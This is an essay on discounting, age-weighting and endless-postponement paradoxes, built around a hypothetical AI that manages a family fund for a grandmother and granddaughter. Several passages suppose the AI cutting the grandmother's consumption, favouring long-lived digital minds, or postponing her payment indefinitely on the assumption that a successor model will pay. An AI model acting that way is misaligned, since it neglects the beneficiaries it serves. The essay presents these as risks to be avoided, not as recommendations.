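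Eden also calculates the best division of consumption for a planner that does not discount between generations. If people discount their own future at 4 per cent, an 80-year-old should consume about 10 per cent as much as a 20-year-old. That figure rises to 79 per cent if people strongly dislike changes in their consumption from year to year. Published estimates of both the discount rate and this dislike vary widely, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

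People who spend their whole lives under such a plan consume less in old age in return for consuming more when young, but people who are already old when it starts only have their consumption cut. An earlier version of Eden's paper, Eden (2021), includes a simulation based on US data in which the best plan immediately cuts the consumption of people in their 80s by more than half and raises that of people in their 20s by 40 per cent. If an AI system took over the family fund in 2026 and adopted such a plan, the grandmother would be worse off.

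*Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy, 2023) explains that a planner who wants to help later generations may also do better by taking from the old than by investing in a poor project. Suppose the planner could take $100 from people today for a project that returns 3 per cent a year, which would give someone $243 in thirty years. If the market return is 5 per cent, the planner could instead let people keep the $100, collect it with interest when they are older, and give it to younger people, who later pay it with further interest to people younger still. After thirty years, the last people to receive the money get $432, and the people who first held it lose no more than they would have lost to the project. This assumes that the planner can move money between people at no cost.

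Eden sees several ways to respond. One can accept that the young should come first, discount later generations after all, override people's impatience about their own lives, or give up on a single objective and let the weights depend on the decision. Under the last option, a planner could treat all ages equally when redistributing money, use a low rate for long-term projects, and defer to people about their own savings. An AI system could do this if it had separate rules for different kinds of decision, but not if it maximised one objective in all of them.

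### One immortal consumer

Many climate-economy models replace the population with a single consumer who lives for ever, which avoids these questions. *Trading Off Generations* (Schneider, Traeger and Winkler, 2012) compares this consumer with an economy of overlapping mortal generations. The two can produce the same yearly totals for consumption and capital in the long run, but generally only with different rates of impatience.

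Mortal people in the model save while young and spend while old, so each person's consumption grows over a lifetime. When the oldest die, newcomers who consume less replace them, so average consumption grows more slowly than any individual's. An economist who sees only the aggregate figures will attribute the slow growth to impatience. In one of the paper's calibrations, people discount their own future at 1.9 per cent, but a model with a single immortal consumer needs a rate of 4.2 per cent to match the same economy. An AI system that treated "the family" or "humanity" as a single client who never dies could make the same mistake, overstating people's impatience and then applying the inflated rate to people who are not yet born.

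An immortal consumer also has no age, so the model cannot show how a plan divides consumption among living people of different ages. Schneider and colleagues find that a planner less impatient than the people it serves gives the oldest people the least. Without a planner, consumption in their model rises with age. They also show that a government cannot achieve the planner's division by taxing wages and savings alone. It would have to treat people differently by age, which they doubt is politically viable. The manager of a family fund already pays each woman separately, so this obstacle would not protect the grandmother.

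### Ten years against two hundred

An agent can also add up the well-being that a person still has ahead. Suppose one beneficiary has ten years left and another, perhaps after some medical advance, has 200. Each is certain to live that long and enjoys one unit of well-being a year. At a rate of δ, the total over T years is

(1 − exp(−δT)) / δ,

or simply T if δ is zero.

| δ | 10 years | 200 years | Endless life | 200-year total ÷ 10-year total |
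|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 200 | No limit | 20 |
| 1 per cent | 9.5 | 86 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 3 per cent | 8.6 | 33 | 33 | 3.8 |

Discounting narrows the gap, because it takes little from the next ten years and a great deal from the years after that. Suppose the agent can save either the person with 200 years left or a group of people with ten years each, and simply picks the larger total. At a rate of zero it saves the group only if there are at least 21 people in it. At 1 per cent ten people are enough, and at 3 per cent four are. So the patient agent is the one whose sums favour the long-lived, even though people often defend patience as a form of equal treatment. (Whether a larger total gives someone a stronger claim is a separate question.)

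At a discount rate of δ, an endless life has a total value of 1/δ, which is 100 units at 1 per cent and 1,000 at 0.1 per cent. At 3 per cent, a 200-year life is worth 99.8 per cent as much as an endless one, so the agent would barely distinguish between them. At zero, the value of an endless life is infinite, and no finite number of ten-year lives could match it.

These totals may seem to contradict Quiggin's claim that, at 3 per cent, a 50-year-old's life counts twice as much as a 25-year-old's, because the person with more years ahead has the larger total in every row of the table. A reader, James Shearer, raised this objection under the 2012 post. If both people live to 75, the younger one has 50 years left and the older one 25, so at 3 per cent the younger one's remaining years are worth about 1.5 times as much. Another reader, Watson Ladd, replied that Quiggin was adding up whole lives.

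At one unit a year, the remaining years come to 25.9 for the younger person and 17.6 for the older one. If both lives are counted in full and discounted to the older person's birth, the totals are 14.1 for the younger person and 29.8 for the older one. The older person's total includes the 25 years before the younger person was born, which are discounted least.

Both calculations are correct, but they suit different decisions. A decision made today, such as whom to rescue, can affect only the years people have left, so the total for the remaining years measures what each person has at stake. The total for whole lives matters more when someone writes a rule that each generation will live under in turn, such as a pension scheme or the fund's own mandate.

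## Should a person with a longer life ahead count for more?

The granddaughter gains more than her grandmother from any benefit that lasts for life, but people who ration health care have argued for decades about whether this gives her a stronger claim. Some add up the years of benefit. Others give similar interests equal weight at the time of the choice, or give priority to people with short lives, or ask how closely each person is tied to their own future. Philosophers and economists developed these positions for human patients, and most of what follows about AI systems extends their arguments.

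### Adding up the years

The standard unit in health economics is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in perfect health counts as one, and being dead counts as zero. *Are all health gains equally important?* explains that analysts usually give every QALY the same weight, whoever gains it. If a hospital can save only one of the two women, and either would live the rest of her life in perfect health, saving the granddaughter produces 61.7 QALYs and saving the grandmother produces 9.8.

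In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims about AI systems that might have minds, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) distinguish a person's moral status from what that person has at stake. They write that two people can have equal moral status, and perhaps the younger should still get a life-saving treatment because she will benefit more from it.

Adding up the years has the awkward consequence that people with shorter lives get less money. In *Utilitarianism and unequal longevities*, Leroux and Ponthière (2009) imagine dividing $120 between two people, one who lives for one period and one who lives for two. With $60 each, the short-lived person spends $60 in a single period and the long-lived person spends $30 in each of two. An extra dollar does less good the more someone already spends in a period, so a planner who wants the largest total evens out spending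 at $40 a period, giving the short-lived person $40 and the long-lived person $80. Leroux and Ponthière describe the short-lived person as penalised "once by Nature and once by Bentham", after the founder of utilitarianism. By the same arithmetic, and ignoring interest, about 86 per cent of the family fund's $100,000 would go to the granddaughter.

A defender could reply that both women would then have the same amount to live on each year, which sounds fair. The reply is reasonable when the person with less time left has already had eighty years, but it would not comfort a 20-year-old who will die at 30. According to Leroux and Ponthière, the problem is that simple addition treats one life of two periods exactly like two lives of one period. They propose keeping the addition but treating a long life as extra income that its owner already receives. If the long life is worth $30 a period, the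 planner evens out spending with that $30 included, and each person gets $60. If it is worth more, the short-lived person gets the larger share.

### Equal weight at the moment of choice

The philosopher Peter Singer holds that we should give equal weight to the like interests of everyone our actions affect. If an interest in living sixty more years is not "like" an interest in living ten, his principle allows adding up the years, as one would expect from a utilitarian. On a stricter reading, everyone who faces death has the same interest in not dying, and the number of years they would gain is irrelevant.

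Many people think public services should not favour those with longer to live. The British health economist Alan Williams describes their argument in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse* (2001). They appeal to a right of equal access to life-saving treatment, because maximising life-years would concentrate emergency care on the young. They ask how you would feel if you paid for health care all your life, never needed it until you were old, and then learned that you were too old to be a priority.

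However, the stricter reading can ignore too much. If one patient will die tomorrow whatever the doctors do and another could live for sixty years, tossing a coin between them seems perverse. The rule also gives little guidance about lasting benefits. An AI system could weigh the two women's interests equally on every day that both are alive, but it would still have to decide whether to count the days after the grandmother's death. If it counts them, it is still adding up years, and if it doesn't, it ignores about five sixths of what the granddaughter stands to gain.

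### Priority to short lives

Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, explores the idea of a "fair innings", which is that everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, perhaps seventy years. On this view, anyone who dies sooner has missed out on something they were due, and anyone who lives longer is "living on borrowed time". The test covers the length and quality of a person's whole life, not just their present condition.

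So we have to distinguish a short life from a short time left. The grandmother has little time left but has had a long life. Suppose she also has a grandson of 20 with an illness that will kill him at 30. Both have about ten years ahead, so adding up the years they would gain gives them equal claims to rescue. On the fair innings view, his claim is much stronger, because without rescue he would die at 20 and she would die at 80.

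A principle that favours short lives therefore gives most old people lower priority. Williams concluded that it requires more discrimination against them than maximising health would, and he accepted this for himself. *One and done?* quotes him calling for "self-restraint by us elderly".

Williams suggested asking the public how much more the grandson's years should count. Suppose half the population can expect to live to 78 and the other half to 73. One policy would give everyone two more years. Another would give the worse-off half four more years and the better-off half none. The total gain is the same, so anyone who prefers the second policy cares about narrowing the gap. The researcher then cuts the worse-off half's gain under the second policy to three years, and then to two. Someone who still prefers that policy at two years would deny the better-off half two more years just to narrow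 the gap, since the worse-off half gains two years either way.

In *A Fair Innings?*, an experiment with 230 members of the British public, Robson, O'Donnell and colleagues found overwhelming support for the fair innings principle, broadly defined. Weights that fall smoothly as a person's lifetime health rises matched people's choices better than weights that drop suddenly once someone has had a fair innings.

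People who will die young are hard to help because nobody can identify them until they die. Fleurbaey, Leroux and Ponthière (2010), in *Compensating the dead?*, therefore propose encouraging everyone to consume more when young. For each life, they ask what steady level of consumption over a normal lifespan the person would find equally good. They favour the policy that makes the lowest of these levels as high as possible. In their simplest model, a second period of life is worth having even without any consumption, and the planner moves all consumption into the first period because short-lived people don't reach the second. They admit that such a policy may look counterintuitive.

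An AI system could follow the idea in moderation by paying benefits early. This would look impatient, but the reason would be that some people won't live to receive a later payment. The system would not have to predict who they are, because the model treats people the same if they differ only in their chances of survival. Compensating people for a low life expectancy is a separate aim, and Leroux and Ponthière show that it is incompatible with compensating those who actually die young.

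Age is also a crude measure of how much well-being someone has had. Old people have had very unequal lives, partly because of injustices of gender, race, class and disability. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, argues that fairness therefore can't justify giving them all low priority. He sees a possible role for age with infants and children, because those who die in childhood are always among the worst-off. An AI system with detailed records could try to estimate each person's lifetime well-being instead of using age, but the grandmother might reasonably object to having it judge how good her eighty years had been.

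### Psychological ties to the future

McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, builds on Parfit's thought experiment in which a surgeon moves each half of a man's brain into a different body and two people wake up. The man can't be both of them, since they are different people, but he seems to have kept most of what matters in survival. McMahan concludes that people have reason to care about their own future because of ties such as memory, belief, desire and character, which come in degrees. The strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on the benefit's size and on how strongly these ties connect them now to the person who will receive it. The ties normally weaken over time, so the granddaughter normally has a stronger interest today in a benefit at 30 than in the same benefit at 70.

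McMahan's account is attractive mainly because of what it implies about early death. If we just add up the years lost, the worst time to die is immediately after coming into existence. Few people believe that an early miscarriage is worse for the one who dies than a death at 20, but Millum (2015) points out in *Age and Death* that QALYs imply this. On McMahan's account, death becomes worse through childhood as the ties develop, and later becomes less bad as less life remains. Millum thinks that a five-year-old already has the ties that matter.

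For adults, the account works rather like a discount rate that differs from person to person, so it too narrows the gap between a person with 200 years left and a person with ten. Someone with advancing dementia might have only weak ties to herself a year from now, so the account would seem to give little weight to the pleasures she could still have next year, which many people would find cruel.

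McMahan limits how much a short future counts against a person in two ways. He thinks the strength of an interest matters less when suffering is at stake, and that it would be rational to fear torture even if one's whole psychology were about to vanish. He also thinks killing a person who has one day left is seriously wrong because it fails to respect that person, however little life it takes away.

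The philosopher John Broome objected that the account leads to changes of plan. Suppose a doctor can treat either a newborn or a young adult, each with a disease that will otherwise kill them in thirty years. Today the adult has the stronger interest in surviving past that date, but in thirty years the one who was a newborn will. A doctor who goes by present interests therefore treats the adult and later wishes to reverse the choice. Millum replies that the ties that matter are those the person will have at the time of death, so the doctor should treat the newborn. For illness, Millum would add up the setbacks to the person's interests at each time the illness affects them.

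An AI system that plans decades ahead would need a rule like this to avoid neglecting small children. It would also have to avoid counting the same interest repeatedly. The granddaughter will have an interest in a good old age when she is 30, 40 and 50, but she will have only one old age. *Stacking time relative interests* (2019), a blog post, discusses how to add up such interests across a life.

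### Four cases

Suppose an AI system has to choose between the two women in four situations. In the first, both are in the same pain for an hour, and it can relieve only one. In the second, both are drowning, and it can rescue only one. In the third, both have lost their hearing, and it has one implant that lasts a lifetime. In the fourth, the family must decide whether to allow a mine that would spoil its land for 200 years, and the system sets how much say each woman gets.

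| Case | Adding up the years | Equal weight now | Priority to short lives | Psychological ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of pain | Tie | Tie | Nearly a tie | Tie |
| A rescue | Granddaughter, by about 6 to 1 | Toss a coin | Granddaughter, who would die at 20 | Granddaughter, by less than 6 to 1 |
| A lifelong implant | Granddaughter, by about 6 to 1 | Toss a coin | Granddaughter, who would be deaf for longer | Granddaughter, by less than 6 to 1 |
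| A say over 200 years | About 6 votes to 1, if votes follow stakes | One vote each | No clear answer | Less than 6 to 1, if votes follow stakes |

The four positions almost agree about pain, because the hour of pain ends long before either woman's lifespan matters. Priority to short lives slightly favors the granddaughter, since she can expect to live to about 82 and her grandmother to about 90. None of the positions gives a system a reason to leave an old woman in pain because she will die sooner. But a strict version of the priority view would put the dying grandson clearly ahead of both women, which seems a poor basis for allocating painkillers.

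In the rescue and the implant cases, three of the four positions favour the granddaughter, though for different reasons. If the implant has to go either to her or to the dying grandson, adding up the years still favours her, by about 62 years to 10. Priority to short lives favours him instead if a year of hearing for someone who dies at 30 counts more than about six times as much as a year for someone who lives to 82. The experiments that Williams proposed could show whether the public would give his years that much extra weight.

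Sometimes the system can avoid the choice. If a surgeon could reuse the implant, the grandson could have it for ten years and the granddaughter for the fifty or so after that. Houses, wheelchairs and many other durable goods outlast their first user, so if the person with less time left borrows them first, the other person only has to wait.

### Beneficiaries who could live for centuries

Adding up the years becomes much more demanding if some beneficiaries are digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They list nine ways digital minds might become super-beneficiaries, including cheap copying, low living costs and more intense pleasures. The listed item closest to a long life is subjective speed. On fast enough hardware, a digital mind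 might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and Shulman and Bostrom think its gain from a longer life should be measured in subjective time. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one would live through the grandmother's remaining 9.8 years in less than four days.

Such digital minds could also need little energy to stay alive. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under simple utilitarianism, humans ought to hand over all their resources and die out once they are no longer useful. Even under a less extreme principle, such as equal benefit per dollar, a basic income would pay for a year of a digital mind's life before it paid for a day of a human's.

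A digital mind need not be long-lived, though. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners might very often delete obsolete minds and replace them with newer ones, as they do with software today. The deleted minds could be mentally mature but very young, and capable of living for a long time. If dying young is a great loss, or is unfair when others live long lives, these minds would have an especially strong claim to the resources they need to keep running. Giving priority to those who have lived less would then favour them over an 80-year-old human, who has already lived much longer.

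On McMahan's account, it matters how a digital mind persists. Parfit thought that a perfect replica would preserve what matters, but McMahan thinks the ties must run through the same functioning parts of one brain. Bostrom and Shulman agree with Parfit, at least about a digital mind that moves from one computer to another. If they are right, a mind with a perfect memory and stable goals could have strong ties to itself centuries ahead, and its present interest in that future would be hardly any weaker for the distance. If the ties had to run through the same hardware, the same mind might have little present interest in anything that happened after it next changed computers.

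One reply to the problem of super-beneficiaries is a compromise. Shulman and Bostrom compare three options: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. The third option is about 99.99 per cent as good as the best one by utilitarian standards. They think it may also be more than 90 per cent as good as the best option for humans, because digital minds could create astronomical wealth. Without that wealth, the compromise would be worth very little to humans, since 0.01 per cent of the family fund is $10.

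Another reply is that communities may favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other groups. They add that a digital assistant may be a closer member of someone's community than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, argues that we should not create super-beneficiaries at all, because their hardware would need scarce metals, and producing ever more of them would damage the environment and use up the materials they need to survive. The argument assumes that future computers will depend on scarce materials much as today's do. It also doesn't address how to share resources with super-beneficiaries that already exist.

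### Weights in official use

Some public bodies have already assigned different monetary values to preventing deaths at different ages. The best-known case is a dispute over the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) analysis of Clear Skies, a proposal to cut pollution from power plants. Seelye and Tierney (2003) reported in the *New York Times* that officials had included an alternative calculation in two environmental studies. It valued preventing the death of someone under 70 at $3.7 million and of someone older at $2.3 million, about 37 per cent less. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*, the EPA had traditionally valued all lives equally. Older Americans protested against what critics called the "senior death discount", and on May 7, 2003 EPA head Christine Todd Whitman announced that the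 agency would stop using it.

The main analysis of Clear Skies found benefits of $93 billion, while the alternative found only $11 billion. Age can explain only part of that gap, so other assumptions must have differed too. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, notes that the EPA also made an estimate using $6.1 million for every life, regardless of age. Even if everyone saved had been over 70, lowering the value of each life from $6.1 million to $2.3 million would have left benefits of about $35 billion.

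A cut of 37 per cent doesn't closely match any of the positions above. Equal weight would mean no cut, and weighting by remaining years would mean a woman of 80 counted for 84 per cent less than a woman of 20. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* traces the figure to a 1982 British survey. Such surveys usually ask what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death, which is weak evidence of how much anyone's life ought to count. On May 30, 2003, the White House official John Graham acknowledged in a memo that recent data did not support the discount. He also told agencies to report benefits both per life and per year of life, so counting years remained part of the official method.

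The Global Burden of Disease study, which measures how much healthy life people lose to illness and early death, has moved towards simply adding up the years lost. Its original method discounted later years at 3 per cent and gave extra weight to years lived in young adulthood, partly because other people depend on young adults. A year lived at 20 counted as about 1.5 years and a year lived at 80 as about 0.5. The 2010 edition dropped both adjustments, so a healthy year now counts the same at every age and however far in the future it falls. A newborn's death therefore counts as the worst of all, which McMahan's account was meant to avoid.

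During the COVID-19 pandemic, some medical bodies used age to break ties. *Systemising triage* reports that the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society favoured patients who had "lived through fewer life stages" when their clinical priority was similar. Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee specified five age ranges to compare. The Belgian Advisory Committee on Bioethics explicitly rejected the idea, as did the Spanish Ministry of Health, which called it a violation of equal human dignity.

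Defenders of rules that favour people with longer lives ahead reply, much as Quiggin did about favouring the young, that everyone is young once. This is a good reply for humans who live under the same rule all their lives, but an AI system could not use it to justify a preference for beings that live for centuries, because an 80-year-old human never gets to be one.

### A share in the decision

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed in 2019 that younger people should have more votes, so that governments would look further ahead. In his sketch, people aged 18 to 27 would have six votes each, and the number would fall by one with each decade of age, reaching one at 68. The granddaughter would have six votes and her grandmother one, which is close to the ratio of their remaining years. Everyone who lived to 68 would have each number of votes in turn.

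The scheme would do less for the very long term than it may seem to. If the mine's effects last 200 years, the granddaughter can expect to live through less than a third of that time. Most of the people who live with the effects after her death are not yet born, so they have no vote, however many she has.

Allocating votes in proportion to remaining years would also be dangerous if some voters were very long-lived. A being with 200 years ahead would have twenty times as many votes as a person with ten, and an immortal being would outvote everyone else. Giving each being one vote would be a problem too, because digital minds may be easy to copy. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

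Having more at stake in a decision does not automatically entitle someone to a larger say in it. A baby cannot vote on family decisions that will greatly affect it, and a trustee has a vote without being a beneficiary. A vote also protects people against others who misjudge their interests. The grandmother needs that protection at least as much as her granddaughter does, particularly if the system managing the fund has estimated that she has little left to lose.

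An AI system can therefore count the granddaughter's extra years when it estimates how the mine would affect each woman, and still give each woman one vote. If it also gave the granddaughter six votes, it might count her longer life twice. Suppose the system asks each woman how much the decision matters to her over the rest of her life, then multiplies her answer by her number of votes. If the mine would harm them equally in each year they are alive, the granddaughter's answer would be about six times her grandmother's, and after the multiplication her view would count nearly 38 times as much.

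## What goes wrong if an agent with no end date never discounts?

An agent that gives every date equal weight and has no end date can nearly always find somebody later whom it could help more than anybody now, so at worst it helps nobody. This is a problem for an AI system with a δ of zero, even though the arguments for a δ of zero seem to suit such a system, which need not share human impatience. Economists and philosophers have used the problem to argue for discounting, but some of their remedies would do little for the grandmother.

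### Endless postponement

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of wine that keeps improving forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes his question: "When should we drink it?" A mortal owner has to drink it before dying. An immortal owner has a reason every day to wait, because the wine will be better tomorrow. No day is the best one to open it, and an owner who keeps waiting for a better day never drinks it, which is the worst outcome.

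The same thing can happen to a learning agent. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent that can collect a single reward at any time. The reward is (k − 1)/k if it acts in cycle k, so it gets 0.5 in the second cycle, 0.9 in the tenth and 0.99 in the hundredth. An agent with a fixed number of cycles waits until the last one, but an agent with no last cycle waits forever and gets nothing. Hutter concludes that "immortal agents are lazy". *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* has an example in which the agent works too hard instead. Ten days of work in a row earn 100 days of holiday, and 100 days of work earn 10,000. An agent with 110 days to live works for ten and rests for the other 100, but one with no end date keeps working to earn a longer holiday and never takes it.

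A short horizon doesn't fix this. Hutter points out that if the agent always looks two cycles ahead, its best plan is to wait now and act in the next cycle. When that cycle comes, it makes the same plan. The family fund's repeated one-year delays would follow the same pattern.

Charities face a similar temptation. Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) gives the example of a foundation with $100 million and a treatment that costs $100 and relieves one patient's symptoms for a year. The foundation could treat a million patients now. If its money earned 5 per cent a year after inflation, it could treat 11.5 million in fifty years' time, or 12 million if it waited another year. *The philanthropist's paradox*, an essay on the EA Forum, explains that a trust told to invest until its money will do the most good may never pay anyone. The essay says the trust might avoid this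 by growing rich enough to solve all the world's problems, or by spending everything shortly before the universe ends, but neither would help a patient who is ill today. According to Galle's *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (2021), US law adds to the temptation because a foundation's tax advantages are worth more the longer it leaves its assets unspent.

An agent can postpone a task forever even if it gains nothing by waiting. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it leaves the button alone today, then tomorrow it will either press it or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Since the button gets pressed either way, the agent sees no harm in waiting. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the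 button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox and note that it requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough. A model could hold back the grandmother's payment for the same reason, confident that the next model would pay her.

In the formal model, an agent that doesn't trust its successor's proofs at all does press the button, but it also can't justify harmless changes to its own code. A more promising fix lets the agent trust only claims that would be proved wrong at some definite date if they were false. "She will be paid by 2030" is such a claim, but "She will be paid eventually" isn't, because it can't be proved wrong at any date. A deadline therefore gives each model something it can check, as well as hurrying the system along.

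Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend a related remedy, which is to bind oneself in advance. In one of their puzzles, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. He accepts, since Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant. Every evening God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts each time, so he stays in Hell forever. Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that each choice was rational and only the pattern was foolish, because people make one decision at a time and a verdict on the pattern gives them no reason to decide differently. They think the man lacks a way to bind himself. If he could commit in advance to exactly 1,000 days in Hell, he would get 2,000 in Heaven. There would still be no best number of days, but almost any number would be better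 than leaving the decision open.

### How much should a patient agent save?

Most agents can spend a little each year and save the rest, so the practical question is how much to save. In the simplest model of growth, an economy or a fund earns a return r on its capital and has no other income. If it saves a share s of that income, its capital grows at the rate sr, and its spending grows at the same rate, so g = sr. Putting this into the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg, gives r = δ + ηsr, and therefore

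s = (r − δ) / (ηr).

If δ is zero, r cancels out and the best saving rate is 1/η. With an η of 1.5, everyone should save two-thirds of their income, whatever the return. The economist Kenneth Arrow used this figure to argue that a zero rate is too demanding. With an η of 1, the saving rate is 100 per cent, so nobody ever spends anything, as in Pollock's wine example.

Suppose the family fund holds $2 million and earns 5 per cent, or $100,000 a year. With a δ of zero and an η of 1.5, it pays out about $33,000 in the first year and raises its payments by 3.3 per cent a year. With a δ of 3 per cent, it pays out about $73,000 in the first year and raises its payments by 1.3 per cent a year. Annual payments under the first plan overtake those under the second only after 39 years, when the granddaughter would be 59 and the grandmother 119.

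Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, call this Arrow's weak argument for discounting. Arrow thought it "not morally acceptable to demand excessively high savings rates" of any generation, and he noted that nations save far less than a zero discount rate implies. Actual savings rates are weak evidence for discounting, since people may save less than they should. The moral objection is more serious, but it shows only that the conclusion is hard to accept. The fault could lie in the value of η, the simple model of growth, or the assumption that people must always do whatever produces the largest total.

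### Can all dates count equally in an endless future?

Arrow's strong argument is that treating all dates equally is logically impossible if the future never ends. He illustrated it with an investment that only people alive now can make. For each unit they give up, later people receive a small extra amount every year forever. Without discounting, the total gain is unlimited however small the yearly amount, so any sacrifice short of their entire income is too small.

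An agent with no end date can't consistently hold both that the timing of benefits doesn't matter and that a plan worse in every year is worse overall. Suppose an endowment plans to produce 1 unit of well-being in its first year, 2 in its second, 3 in its third and so on without end. Starting a year late would produce 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every benefit would still arrive in full, one year later, so if timing doesn't matter, the two plans are equally good. But the late start produces one unit less in every year, so by the second claim it is worse. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses this example and gives up the first claim, concluding that delaying the whole endless series makes it worse.

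One can weaken equal treatment to avoid this contradiction. The weaker rule says only that swapping the well-being of a limited number of years makes no difference. Economists usually combine it with the rule that improving one year without harming another makes the whole plan better. The two rules are consistent, but other difficulties follow:

- Tjalling Koopmans proved in 1960 that a ranking must show impatience somewhere if it respects improvements and is continuous. Roughly, a continuous ranking doesn't jump when a plan changes very slightly.
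- Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous ranking of all endless plans can satisfy both rules.
- Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that, even without continuity, no method of giving each plan an ordinary number as its score can satisfy both.

The last result matters most for software, because engineers usually build an agent to maximise a number. *Evaluating the Infinite* reports later work by William Zame, Luc Lauwers and Ram Sewak Dubey showing that any ranking that satisfies both rules, even one that doesn't use numbers, either leaves some pairs of plans unranked or depends on the axiom of choice. This mathematical principle guarantees that certain objects exist without showing how to construct them, so nobody could write such a complete ranking as a program.

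Maximising the average reward per year would avoid having to add up rewards over an endless future, but it would be disastrous for short-lived people. That average is the same whether or not the first ten years go badly, because the future is endless, so an agent could neglect the grandmother for the rest of her life without lowering it. An agent that respects every improvement therefore can't use this average.

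It is less clear how much the theorems should worry anyone. Chichilnisky and colleagues give evidence that Koopmans had a single consumer in mind, and report that Diamond later argued against using such results to settle how much future generations count. The universe may also end, but *Evaluating the Infinite* points out that the expected total could be infinite even if the future is finite. If the yearly chance of extinction were one in two, then one in three, then one in four and so on, humanity would certainly die out eventually, yet its expected lifespan would be infinite. The same is true if the yearly risk is constant and an agent thinks every value between zero and 1 per cent is equally likely.

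### Which replies protect people alive now?

Replies to these arguments can make endless totals finite or reduce the sacrifice that present people have to make, but few do both. The saving rates in this table assume a 5 per cent return and, unless stated otherwise, an η of 1.5.

| Reply | Share of income saved | Are endless totals finite? | Do present people keep more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (δ of zero) | 67 per cent | Not in general | – |
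| Raise η to 3 | 33 per cent | Not in general | Yes, if later people are richer |
| Allow for technical progress | 22 per cent | Not in general | Yes |
| Discount for a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction | 65 per cent | Yes, if the risk stays constant | Hardly |
| Set δ at 0.1 per cent | 65 per cent | Yes, if well-being has a limit | Hardly |
| Leave some plans unranked | 67 per cent | No, but totals are unnecessary | No |
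| Limit what anyone must give up | Depends on the limit | No | Yes |

Stern's review combined a δ of 0.1 per cent with an η of 1, which at a 4 per cent return implies saving 97.5 per cent of income. In reply, the economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a higher η. Geir Asheim and Wolfgang Buchholz have shown that this method is very flexible. In a broad class of models, almost any efficient plan in which consumption never falls becomes the best plan if extra consumption loses its value at a suitable rate.

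Raising η to get a comfortable saving rate also commits a planner to much more redistribution today. With an η of 3, a dollar does eight times as much good for someone who consumes half as much, so giving money to that person is worthwhile as long as less than seven-eighths of it is lost in the transfer. A high η limits saving only when later people will be richer. If the granddaughter were going to be poor in old age, raising η would give the fund a stronger reason to save for her at her grandmother's expense.

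Technical progress makes later people richer without anyone having to save for them. Suppose technology raises incomes at a steady rate g, and capital earns a third of all income while wages make up the rest. The capital stock, K, must then also grow at g, so people save g × K. Capital earns r × K, which is a third of income, so saving is g/r times a third of income. With a δ of zero, g/r is 1/η, or two-thirds, and the saving rate is about 22 per cent, much lower than Arrow's figure. The fund earns no wages, so this doesn't help it directly, but the granddaughter will probably earn some. If her salary will rise without the fund's help, the system can spend more on her grandmother now.

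Chichilnisky and colleagues favour discounting only for the chance of extinction, which answers the strong argument but does little to answer the weak one. They weight each generation by the probability that it will exist, so everyone who does exist counts equally. Their method works if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and there are upper and lower limits to how well a life can go. With a steady extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, which is enough to make the totals finite. But the best saving rate falls only from 67 to 65 per cent, and if the population grows, later generations as a whole gain weight for a time.

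A tiny discount rate δ has the same effect on the arithmetic but lacks the same justification. It does stop the agent in Hutter's example from waiting forever, because each extra cycle of waiting gains less than the one before. An agent that discounts at 0.1 per cent per cycle acts in the 32nd cycle. But if money does good in proportion to its amount, that agent will keep holding an endowment that grows at 5 per cent a year, because each year's delay gains far more than the discount takes away.

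A tiny δ does little to limit the sacrifice required of people now, as Arrow's example of a perpetual investment shows. Suppose each unit that people give up this year produces a hundredth of a unit every year from then on. At a δ of 0.1 per cent, that stream is worth ten units. If later people would otherwise be as rich as people are now and η is 1.5, people should give up 78 per cent of this year's income. A δ of 1 per cent would eliminate the sacrifice, but a rate that high brings back the objections to discounting future lives.

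One can also compare plans without assigning each an infinite total. Under the overtaking criterion, one plan is better than another if its running total moves ahead at some date and stays ahead. This treats dates equally in the weaker sense and respects every improvement, but it leaves some pairs of plans unranked. It ranks each day for drinking Pollock's wine above the day before, so no day is best. In Arrow's example, it ranks a larger sacrifice above a smaller one. *Evaluating the Infinite* refines this approach with infinite numbers but explicitly leaves the paradoxes of endless choice for others to solve.

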